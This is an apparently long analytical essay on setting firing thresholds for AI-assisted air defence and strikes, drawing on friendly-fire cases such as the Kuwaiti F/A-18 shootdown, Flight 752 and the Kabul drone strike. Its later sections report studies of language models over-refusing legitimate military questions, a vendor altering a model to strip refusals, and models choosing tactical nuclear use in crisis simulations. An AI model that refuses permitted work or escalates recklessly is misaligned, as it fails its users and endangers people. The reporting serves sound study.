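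Central Command at first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a missile battery on the ground. But the Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. People familiar with the episode also told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Central Command's statement is compatible with these reports if "air defenses" includes fighters. All six airmen ejected and survived.

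The cause is still not publicly known. The defence publisher Janes describes the single-pilot account as uncorroborated. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, list the three jets as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that the enemy didn't shoot them down, but it doesn't explain the mistake.

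The best evidence linking the shootdown to Port Shuaiba is that Ukrainska Pravda and Air & Space Forces Magazine both describe the Kuwaitis as "on edge". The description is plausible, but it comes from people other than the pilot. Kuwait was also under attack, so its forces had reason to be nervous whether or not the Americans had lost anyone.

The drone strike gave the pilot little reason to suspect a crewed fighter, but he may have had better reasons. Central Command said that Iranian aircraft were among the attackers, and that week a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to an air base, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). Iranian F-5 pilots have claimed that they bombed an American camp in northern Kuwait, and that the raid confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. The pilots have an obvious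 motive to boast, but if their claim is true, enemy jets had just crossed Kuwait at low level. That would justify far more suspicion of a fast jet than the previous day's drone strike would.

The pilot may also have been close enough to see what he was shooting at. Unverified video shows the F/A-18 and an F-15E in the same frame, and the damage fits a short-range, heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make this mistake, unless ground controllers had wrongly directed the pilot and he saw what he expected to see. That would resemble the "scenario fulfillment" that Navy doctors suspected on the Vincennes. The former pilot also thought that a pilot might launch one missile by accident, but not three. But if the jets were flying together, one wrong belief about the group could account for all three shots. TWZ also considers whether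 the pilot fired deliberately, but finds that hard to believe. If he did, the case is not evidence about thresholds.

A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot normally queries the aircraft's IFF, identifies it by eye if it gives no friendly reply, and fires only if it shows hostile intent. It is unknown whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A gate on the Kuwaiti jet could have held each missile until the pilot had completed these steps. It could also have compared the target's position with a list of coalition flights, and neither check would have required measuring the pilot's fear.

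### Flight 752, 2020

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran at 06:12 on 8 January 2020, about an hour late. Less than three minutes later an Iranian missile exploded beside it, and a second followed. All 176 people on board died.

Five days earlier, an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran had retaliated by firing missiles at American troops in Iraq about four hours before the flight took off, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards unit that fired said the operator had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles and had ten seconds to decide.

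In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority found that the missile unit had moved during the night and that its crew had not properly realigned the radar, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator reported the target to his coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. He fired within about a minute of detecting the aircraft, without the reply his orders required.

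The investigators were from Iran, which had fired the missiles, so their account should be treated with some caution. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack but concluded that Iran had left much unexplained.

Fear of an attack probably mattered here, since an operator expecting cruise missiles is more likely to take a low, fast track for one. However, Iran's air defences had not recently missed an attack, unless we count the killing of Soleimani, which happened in another country. The misaligned radar and the failed message would have been dangerous on a calmer night too, but the operator would probably have waited.

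An AI using the same radar would have had the same 107-degree error. To catch the error, the AI would have needed a second source, such as the position signals that airliners broadcast. If every airliner appeared 107 degrees away from its broadcast position, the most likely explanation would be a misaligned radar. The AI could then have refused to fire on anything until someone had realigned the radar.

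### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, as the jet was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both airmen ejected safely. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed it.

Yemen's Houthi rebels were attacking around that time and claimed to have launched eight drones and 17 cruise missiles, though their spokesman had a record of exaggeration (Fortune, 2024). The Gettysburg had not lost anyone, and no Houthi missile had hit an American warship during the campaign. Like those who shot down flight 752, the Gettysburg's crew feared an attack but had not recently failed to stop one.

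The Navy's investigators put much of the blame on other causes. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The troubled systems included the ship's IFF equipment, and the crew had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group. The investigators also faulted the captain's decision to fire, given the information available to him.

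An AI on the cruiser would have needed the carrier's landing schedule and information that the cruiser's IFF was unreliable. Navy jets return to their carrier after every mission, so a track heading for the carrier at landing time is weak evidence of a missile.

### Why the order of events proves little

Of the mistaken shootdowns described so far, only the one in Kuwait came within a day of a deadly attack that the defences had missed.

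| Mistaken shootdown | Last deadly air or missile attack on the same side | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | USS Stark, May 1987 | nearly 14 months |
| Patriot batteries, March and April 2003 | None on the areas they were defending | – |
| Flight 752, January 2020 | Killing of Soleimani in Baghdad | 5 days |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Tower 22 in Jordan, January 2024 | nearly 11 months |
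| Kuwait, March 2026 | Port Shuaiba | 21 hours |

People can remember a loss for much longer than a day, and the Vincennes's crew certainly knew about the Stark. But the longer the gap allowed between a loss and a shootdown, the easier it is to find an earlier loss for almost any shootdown. In 1994, American F-15s shot down two American helicopters over Iraq after their pilots looked at them, killing 26 people, and no missed air attack explains that mistake.

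The list was also built from shootdowns, so it leaves out losses that no mistaken shootdown followed. At Tower 22, a small American base, a drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the mother of one of the dead said the troops had had time to warn people to take cover. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes commanders afterwards moving defensive aircraft until they found the right positions. That is a sensible response to a loss, and it doesn't require anyone to fire on weaker evidence. Dhahran offers little evidence either way, because the fighting stopped three days after the Scud hit the barracks.

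Even a complete list would mislead if it ignored how busy the sky was. Heavy attacks make it more likely both that a drone will get through and that defenders will fire on a friendly aircraft. Suppose one day in ten of a war is heavy, and four in five heavy days are followed by another. On a heavy day there is a 20% chance of a deadly hit and a 10% chance of a mistaken shootdown, while on a quiet day the chances are 1% and 0.5%. Suppose also that earlier losses have no effect on mistakes. The chance of a mistaken shootdown is still about 5.8% on the day after a deadly hit and 1.3% on other days. Comparing those two figures would suggest that a loss makes a mistake more than four times as likely, when the difference arises only because heavy days tend to follow one another.

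The evidence that fear of an attack leads to mistaken shootdowns is somewhat better than the evidence that a past loss does. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg and the operator in Tehran all expected an attack, and all mistook a harmless aircraft for the threat they expected. But crews who expect attacks usually have good reason to, and in all three cases there was also a fault in the equipment or in how people used it. A case from offensive operations better fits the stronger claim that a past loss makes such mistakes likelier. In August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul three days after a bombing there killed 13 American troops.

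### Records that would settle it

For Kuwait, the most useful evidence would be the pilot's radio exchanges with his controllers, the IFF logs of all four aircraft, and any change in Kuwait's rules for firing between the two events. Radar recordings would show whether Iranian jets were nearby at 7:03. The case that caution had dropped without good reason would be much stronger if the rules had not changed, no Iranian jet was close, and the pilot had skipped an identification step he normally completed. It would be much weaker if controllers were tracking a real raid and gave him the wrong position.

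Testing whether missed attacks generally make mistaken shootdowns more likely would require records of the shots that crews didn't fire. An investigator would compare how much evidence crews required before and after a loss, on days with similar numbers of attacks and friendly flights. Suppose that crews held fire on 95 of 100 doubtful friendly tracks before a loss, but on only 80 of 100 similar tracks afterwards. If attacks had also become more common, the investigator would calculate how many of the 15 extra shots the higher base rate justified. Air forces and navies rarely publish such data, and even the Army's report on Port Shuaiba has more than 50 pages blanked out.

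Researchers could run a quicker test in simulators. They could give two groups of crews the same tracks and information about the enemy, but show one group a recent attack that killed colleagues and the other an attack of the same size that the defences stopped. Both groups would have equal reason to expect more attacks. The first group would have some reason to trust its defences less, so the researchers would have to tell both groups how often those defences work. Any remaining difference in mistaken shootdowns would then come from the deaths.

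### Fixing the threshold in advance

If losses distort judgement, one remedy is to set the rules for firing in peacetime and stop a shaken crew from relaxing them. A designer could fix the values of W and M for each kind of target, and set a minimum probability for firing on aircraft that may have people on board. An AI using those settings would apply the same standard before and after a loss such as Port Shuaiba.

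Keeping the base rate fixed as well would be a mistake. According to the Army's report, planners expected the port's commercial role to deter Iran from attacking it. Suppose an AI was similarly optimistic and assumed that one track in 1,000 was hostile when the true share was one in ten. If it then picked up a reading that a missile was five times as likely as a decoy to produce, it would put the chance of a missile at about 0.5%, when the true chance was about 36%. It would hold fire, because the threshold for an unmanned missile is about 1%.

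A better design would update the base rate by a rule written in advance. It might count attackers among recent tracks and combine them with the peacetime estimate, which was one in 1,000. How quickly it adapts depends on how much weight that old estimate gets:

- If the old estimate counts as much as 1,000 tracks, and 20 of the next 200 tracks are attackers, the new estimate is only about 1.8%. The system is far too slow.
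- If it counts as much as 100 tracks, the same day raises the estimate to about 6.7%, which is much closer to the true 10%.
- If it counts as much as ten tracks, a single attacker among the next five tracks also raises the estimate to about 6.7%. The system now overreacts as badly as a frightened crew might.

Such a rule counts a drone that kills six people and one that falls into the sea as equal evidence of how often the enemy attacks. People find it difficult to weigh the two equally, which is probably the best argument for letting software keep the count. The rule should also count drones and crewed jets separately, so that a wave of Shaheds doesn't raise the estimated chance that a fighter is Iranian.

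Commanders would still need a way to change M when they learn that their defences are less effective than they thought. They could require approval from a second officer, away from the unit that suffered the loss. The change could also expire after a day unless someone renews it with evidence. In Kuwait there were 21 hours to do this. A ship under continuous attack may have only minutes, and its captain would need to be able to lower the threshold for missiles and drones alone, without lowering the minimum that protects aircraft with people on board.

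## The view that mission type is the wrong basis

The words "defensive" and "offensive" may be a poor basis for thresholds. A captain who may lower the threshold for firing at missiles and drones, but not at crewed aircraft, already treats two kinds of defensive shot differently. In the legal version of this view, an attack must pass the same test whichever side started the fighting. In the practical version, thresholds should vary with features of the situation, such as whether anyone is aboard the target.

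### One legal test

Additional Protocol I counts violence "in offence or in defence" as an attack, so the duties it places on attackers bind defenders too. Its preamble adds that the rules protect people regardless of the origin of the war or the cause each side claims. An army repelling an invasion therefore has the same duties as the invader. If defenders had looser rules, nearly every army would claim them, since governments at war usually say they are defending themselves.

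The protocol's rules on attacks cover war at sea only where it may affect civilians on land, so they may not apply to a ship that fires at an aircraft over open water. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), a non-binding restatement by legal experts, applies the same definition of an attack to war at sea. The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the manual's articles on self-defence in *Article 3--6*. They allow a state under attack to use only the force it needs, and only if the law of armed conflict doesn't otherwise prohibit it, so self-defence adds a limit on force without removing any existing ones.

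This is a good reason for an AI to run the same legal checks on every order, but not to use the same threshold everywhere, because the same test can produce different results in different conditions. For example, what a crew can feasibly check depends on how much time it has. Governments can also require more certainty than the law does, and the United States has required different levels of certainty for strikes it describes as self-defence and for other strikes.

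### Five features

A weapon's mission can change during use. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that we can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. Lundgren and Wood give the example of armed drones sent only to find the enemy and then ordered to strike. Their mission changes mid-flight, although the people on the ground are the same.

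A designer could replace the mission's name with five features, which affect the decision in different ways:

- **People aboard the target or near it** raise W, the harm a mistaken shot would do.
- **Whether the act can be repeated or undone** changes both costs. A second chance to strike lowers M, the harm of wrongly holding fire, and a chance to abort the weapon in flight lowers W.
- **The base rate** changes the probability that the target is hostile and leaves the threshold alone.
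- **The time left** limits how much the system can find out before it has to choose.
- **A person who can be asked** makes deferral possible, if that person knows something the system doesn't.

The system doesn't have to be certain about a feature to use it. Suppose a track has a 30% chance of being a missile that would kill 37 sailors and a 2% chance of being an airliner with 290 people on board, and is otherwise a decoy. Holding fire leads to about 11 expected deaths and firing to about 6, so the ship should fire. If the chance of an airliner were 5% instead, firing would lead to about 15 expected deaths, so the ship should hold fire.

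The chance to abort matters less. If the crew have a 50% chance of noticing a mistake and destroying their interceptor in flight, W for the possible airliner falls from 290 to 145, and the threshold falls from 89% to 80%.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, presented the results of its first review at a press briefing on 17 September (transcript in U.S. Central Command, 2021).

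In the 36 hours before the strike, the Americans received more than 60 reports of imminent attacks, some of which conflicted with the drone footage. Several reports mentioned a white Corolla. At 8:52, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. As many as six drones were watching the compound, and they followed the car for eight hours.

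The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the strike team apparently didn't know that one of his stops was the organisation's office. They thought a laptop bag fitted the pattern of the airport bombing, and they mistook containers of water for explosives. At 16:51 he backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, the closest he had come all day, and the missile hit two minutes later.

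American officers gave the strike two labels. In a Pentagon briefing that CNN (2021) carried the next day, a general called it an "over-the-horizon airstrike", meaning one launched from outside the country, and then a "self-defense strike". In September, McKenzie rejected any comparison with over-the-horizon strikes, which he said would follow different rules, allow more time to study the target and probably have to meet a higher standard. The team in Kabul had needed only "reasonable certainty", whereas many other American strikes require "near certainty", as Just Security points out. The self-defence label therefore came with a lower standard, even though a mistake would kill just as many people.

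McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but also that the team lacked "the luxury of time" to learn the driver's habits. Eight hours is short for studying someone's routine, but it is about a thousand times longer than a ship's crew may have to judge a missile.

U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the findings of the second official review, by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. Said found that the car had posed no risk to American forces. He found no violation of law and thought the choice of rules of engagement "understandable" given the threat. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). His recommendations covered confirmation bias, information sharing and how teams check for civilians before a strike.

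Several features called for restraint:

- **People nearby.** Video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News.
- **Someone to ask.** Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts in another location had seen signs of children, but that their information didn't reach the team in time.
- **Base rate.** The Corolla is Afghanistan's most common car and often appears in threat reports, so seeing one at a suspect address was weak evidence, much like a missing IFF reply in 2003.
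- **A second chance.** The car was parked, with drones overhead. If it had left for the airport, the team could have fired then.
- **Time.** At 40 km/h the car needed about four and a half minutes to reach the airport, long enough for a call to the analysts.

The second chance was imperfect because a missile fired at a car in traffic might kill other people. McKenzie said this was partly why the team fired while the car was parked.

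The stakes, however, favoured firing, because another bomb like the one at the airport might have killed 180 people. If the team had known that a strike would kill nine people besides the driver, the earlier formula for strikes with bystanders would give a threshold of (1 + 9)/(1 + 180), or about 6%. If the team also had a 90% chance of stopping the car later on the road without killing anyone else, M, the number of people the strike could be expected to save, would fall from 180 to 18 and the threshold would rise to 53%. American troops had also closed the airport gates. If that halved the likely death toll, M would fall to 9 and the threshold would reach 100%, because the strike would kill as many bystanders as it could be expected to save.

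But the team believed there were no civilians in the courtyard. With no bystanders and M at 18, the threshold is only about 5%, so their mistake about who was in the courtyard mattered as much as their mistake about the car. An AI with the same video might have missed the child too. To do better, it would have had to treat a courtyard among houses as probably occupied and hold the missile until the analysts answered.

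### Who chooses the label

If an AI is less likely to refuse an order labelled defensive, anyone who wants a strike approved has a reason to label it that way. Most strikes can be described as defensive, since destroying an enemy's weapons usually prevents some later attack.

Suppose commanders request 100 strikes. Twenty are meant to stop an imminent attack, and two of those are unjustified. The other 80 are planned strikes, of which 32 are unjustified. The AI stops 20% of unjustified orders labeled defensive and 80% of those labeled offensive. If commanders label the strikes honestly, about 8 unjustified strikes go ahead. If they relabel half of the planned strikes as defensive, about 18 go ahead. The number rises even though the AI works as before, because the defensive category now contains many strikes its threshold was never meant for.

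A mission can be mislabelled without anyone lying. *Pentagon*, in The News International, reports Said's conclusion that the drone operators in Kabul believed they were taking "a legitimate defensive action". The ground commander at Kunduz also authorised his strike under self-defence rules. An AI in either case would have started from the same label as the people did, one chosen in good faith on bad information.

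An enemy can also exploit the mission label by staging the signs of an attack. He might send a cheap drone towards a ship as an airliner passes overhead, hoping the crew will shoot down the airliner. If ISIS-K had wanted to provoke mistaken strikes, it could easily have done so by spreading talk of a white Corolla.

Features can be manipulated too. A commander can understate how much time is left, and an enemy can hide a launcher among civilians. But an AI can check some of these features itself, for instance by measuring how far a car is from the airport. It can't measure whether a strike is "defensive", because that depends partly on what the person ordering it intends.

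### Five cases compared

The table gives each feature an illustrative score from 0 to 2, where 0 favours firing at once and 2 favours holding fire or asking someone. The last two columns compare a single threshold for each mission with the threshold the cost formula gives for each case.

| Case | Time | People | Repeat or undo | Base rate | Someone to ask | Total | Threshold by mission | Threshold by formula |
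|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned missile at sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Unidentified aircraft near a ship | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1% | 89% |
| Planned strike on a building | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 95% | 95% |
| Mobile launcher about to fire | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 9% |
| Nuclear order | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Mission type gives a sensible threshold for the missile, the building and the nuclear order. It fails for the aircraft, which has the same mission type as the missile, and for the launcher, which has the same type as the building. In the earlier launcher example, 20 lives are at stake if the AI wrongly holds fire and two if it wrongly fires. If the AI estimates a 60% chance that the vehicle is real, it should expect 12 deaths from holding fire and 0.8 from firing, but a 95% threshold would still make it hold fire.

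Adding up the scores isn't a good way to set thresholds either. The nuclear order gets a lower total than the building because the scale stops at 2, whether a mistake would kill 42 people or a million. And if the crew facing the aircraft had no time and nobody to ask, the total for that case would drop from 7 to 5, even though an airliner would still have as many passengers. The scores are useful as a checklist of what the AI needs to find out. To set the threshold, designers should put the numbers of people and the chance of a later strike into the formula.

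### The case for mission categories

Supporters of mission categories can reply that a threshold is only useful if someone can set it before the fighting starts. Navies know in advance that a ship's close-in gun will shoot at incoming missiles, and an inspector can see that the gun is fixed to the deck without having to judge anyone's intent. Lundgren and Wood doubt that offensive and defensive weapons can be cleanly separated, but they still think the terms can be useful rules of thumb. They point out that a weapon fixed to a ship or a site will usually be defending it, and that people generally find defensive force easier to justify.

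Categories are also much easier to test. If an AI makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Testing three mission types to that standard takes 900 trials, while testing every combination of five features with three levels each takes 72,900, because there are 243 combinations.

However, the smaller test may include too few airliners to show how often the AI would shoot one down. Suppose 1% of the trials for the defensive mission involve an airliner. Three hundred trials would then include about three airliners, and an AI that shoots down one airliner in three would have about a 30% chance of sparing all of them, so it could pass the test.

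The strongest reply is that people have to judge the features of each case, and they judge badly under pressure. If the team in Kabul had entered its beliefs into a feature-based AI, it would have reported a bomb on board, no civilians nearby and only minutes to act, and the AI would have approved the strike. A fixed threshold of 95% certainty for every drone strike would at least have kept the team's sense of urgency from affecting the decision, though it wouldn't have helped if they were also 95% sure that the car held a bomb.

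Mission categories may help auditors less than their supporters expect. At the Pentagon briefing on 30 August, the general cited large secondary explosions as evidence that the car had carried explosives. Central Command later concluded that a propane tank was the most likely cause. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) says that the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the morning after the strike, but didn't officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September. An auditor who checked only whether the team had applied the right rules for self-defence would have found little wrong. A record of the AI's assessment of each feature, and the source of its information, would have shown that nobody had confirmed the courtyard was empty.

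### A default that features can adjust

A combined rule would use the mission to set a default threshold and the features to adjust it. The American exemption for local defence already works somewhat like this, since it names a mission but adds conditions about the target and the operator. A similar rule for a refusing AI could have four parts:

1. Designers set the default from the weapon's task before anyone deploys it. The person ordering a strike can't change it by calling the strike self-defence.
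2. Any credible sign of civilians, or of a cheap chance to wait, can raise the threshold or make the AI ask someone.
3. Lowering the threshold takes evidence about this particular target from outside the unit that wants to fire. Where people may be aboard or nearby, it never falls below a fixed minimum, such as 50%.
4. The AI records each feature, its source and its effect on the threshold.

In Kabul, the requirement for evidence about the particular target would have mattered most. The 60 reports came from outside the strike team and gave good reason to expect an attack somewhere in the city, but they contained very little about Ahmadi's car. Under this rule, the reports could have justified closing the gates and watching more cars, but the threshold for the strike would have stayed at the default.

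The rule would correct both mistakes in the table, but not completely. For the unidentified aircraft, the chance of passengers would raise the threshold from 1% to 89%. For the launcher, video of it raising its missile could lower the threshold from 95% to the 50% minimum, still far above the formula's 9%. If the AI thought the launcher was 40% likely to be real, it would hold fire and accept 8 expected deaths to avoid 1.2. That is a lot of deaths to accept to protect people in vehicles that only look like launchers, and a government might reasonably choose a lower minimum for this case.

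The nuclear default needs the least adjustment, because nuclear orders arrive through their own channel and a commander gains nothing by disguising another kind of strike as a nuclear one. Confirmed nuclear explosions at home are the obvious evidence for lowering the default, because the case for obeying an order is stronger when the order is to retaliate.

Because the AI raises its threshold for firing more easily than it lowers it, an enemy could protect its launchers by making them look civilian. Designers would have to limit how far one unconfirmed sign can raise the threshold. They would also have to test the adjustments, but could start with the feature that changes the result most, which is whether people are aboard. Testing each of the three missions with people aboard, with nobody aboard, and with no way to tell would make nine groups, or 2,700 trials in total.

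The default matters most when the system cannot tell whether a track has people aboard, as may happen on a ship whose IFF and data links have failed. A default of 1% would put airliners at risk, and one of 89% would let missiles through. If the system has the day's flight schedule in memory, it can still estimate the chance that the track is an airliner. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of a missile, it should fire only if that estimate is below about 4%.

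## Whether current AI models can refuse differently by mission

A rule that sets a high threshold for firing on airliners and a low one for missiles works only if the AI can tell them apart. The main published tests of refusal don't show whether it can. They measure how often language models decline to answer written questions, and none of them gives a model a weapon and an order to fire.

### Language models and weapon-control software

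Unlike a language model, weapon-control software such as Patriot's uses criteria that engineers write for each kind of target. It can therefore already treat missiles and aircraft differently, although Patriot misclassified aircraft as missiles in 2003.

A language model learns to refuse from examples of requests that its developers want it to decline, and it then declines similar requests. This training doesn't make it estimate how likely an engagement is to be justified and compare that estimate with a threshold, so rewording a request may affect its answer more than changing the facts would. But it can read a no-strike list or a commander's written order, which makes it better suited to advising people or checking orders than to tracking missiles. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes American planners using Anthropic's language model Claude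 alongside the Maven targeting software every day.

### Questions about military law

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules. The rules came from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on the rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. Three AI models drafted the questions, and people checked that the source text supported each answer.

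One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm isn't excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. Other questions, such as one about an admiral's financial disclosure form, have nothing to do with firing.

The study's false refusal rate is the share of these questions that a model declines to answer. Every question is legitimate, so every refusal counts as a mistake. Johns and colleagues counted any reply that didn't match one of the three options as a refusal, so the rate could also include badly formatted answers.

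Refusals were rare. The study claims 21 models but lists results for 20, and 14 of those refused nothing. The other six refused 33 questions between them, about 0.3% of all the answers:

| Model | Questions refused, out of 519 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 9 | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 92.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6 | 93.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 92.1% |
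| LLaMA 4 17B | 2 | 94.3% |

Wrong answers were much more common. Even the two most accurate models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, got nearly 5% of the questions wrong, and Mistral 7B got about 19% wrong. The models were better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and a gate that checks orders would need to do both.

A few refusals concerned weapons control status, the standing order on when air defenders may fire. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander who changes the status in effect moves the threshold for firing for a whole unit, so an AI that varied its threshold by mission would have to understand these orders.

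Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B both refused questions about weapons control status, but very few, since they refused only nine questions in the whole test. Johns and colleagues suspect that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered the models' filters against violence. That is plausible, but they don't report rewording the questions to check. Refusing to explain a term such as "weapons tight" is also different from refusing to fire.

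### Questions from soldiers

Models refuse far more often when the questions are blunter. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The questions' main author had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse, so the results don't show how often models refuse ordinary military questions.

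The team tested 31 public models and three military ones. These are some of the results for public models:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded, blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
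| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

A model has no single refusal rate that a navy could look up before installing it, because the rate varies with the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions but none of the questions in ARMOR 2025, and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of one set and 1.3% of the other. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering, so the rate also depends on the settings. Most of the blank replies probably came from filters outside the model, and a military customer could have those filters removed.

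FitzGerald and colleagues then altered one of their own military models to refuse less. The original answered only 3% of the veterans' questions. One altered version answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2%. Another answered 93%, but its scores fell by about 14% on the military tests and 5.6% on general ones. Its score fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport plane but by only 4% on cyber questions.

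Besides making the model more likely to comply, the alterations may have made it worse at telling justified orders from unjustified ones, but nobody tested that.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion that armed forces need models trained from the start not to refuse. That interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but independent researchers can't easily repeat the main test because the veterans' questions are private. US military members and civil servants can ask to audit the questions.

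FitzGerald and colleagues aim for zero refusals, which makes sense for a reference tool that answers soldiers' questions but less sense for a gate that can block a strike. They would remove only the safety behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, but a gate does this when it blocks an unlawful strike. Their test contains no order that a model ought to refuse, so a model that obeyed every order could get a perfect score.

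### Simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the game occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

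Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games, which Computer Weekly misreported as the share in which the models launched nuclear strikes.

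GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. It is therefore unclear whether the model adjusted its threshold because losing at the deadline was final, which made holding back more harmful.

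The games don't measure whether a model would refuse a real order. The models played the president, whereas an AI that could refuse would receive the president's order and check it. The models also had no authentication codes to check or legal advice to weigh, and they had to choose an action every turn. A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in a game may therefore not predict whether it would object to a real launch order. The results are a better reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis than a basis for predicting how it would check orders.

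### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over whether a company may allow its AI to be used in some military missions but not others. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The dispute came to involve two different kinds of limit, contracts that forbid a use and models that decline an order.

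In a phone call in December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rules would stop Claude from helping to shoot down missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes hypersonic missiles, while in the version carried by Dnes.bg's *Компания за $380 млрд. срещу Пентагона*, a nuclear missile is 90 seconds from its target.

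People on the administration's side say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have let Claude support missile defence. Albergotti adds that Amodei told the Pentagon in February that it could use Claude to automate missile defence.

By its own account, Anthropic therefore distinguished missile defence from the autonomous weapons it excluded. Its main public statement, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), is less clear. It defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involvement, and doesn't mention missile defence. Read literally, the definition would cover an unsupervised interceptor battery.

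The Pentagon's public position did not distinguish between missions. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike* that Sean Parnell, its spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions.

An exemption for missile defence is reasonable because mistakenly shooting at an unmanned missile does little harm, and with 90 seconds left, permission has to be given in advance. But the exemption only works if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft. The Patriot computer failed to do this when it misclassified the British Tornado as a missile.

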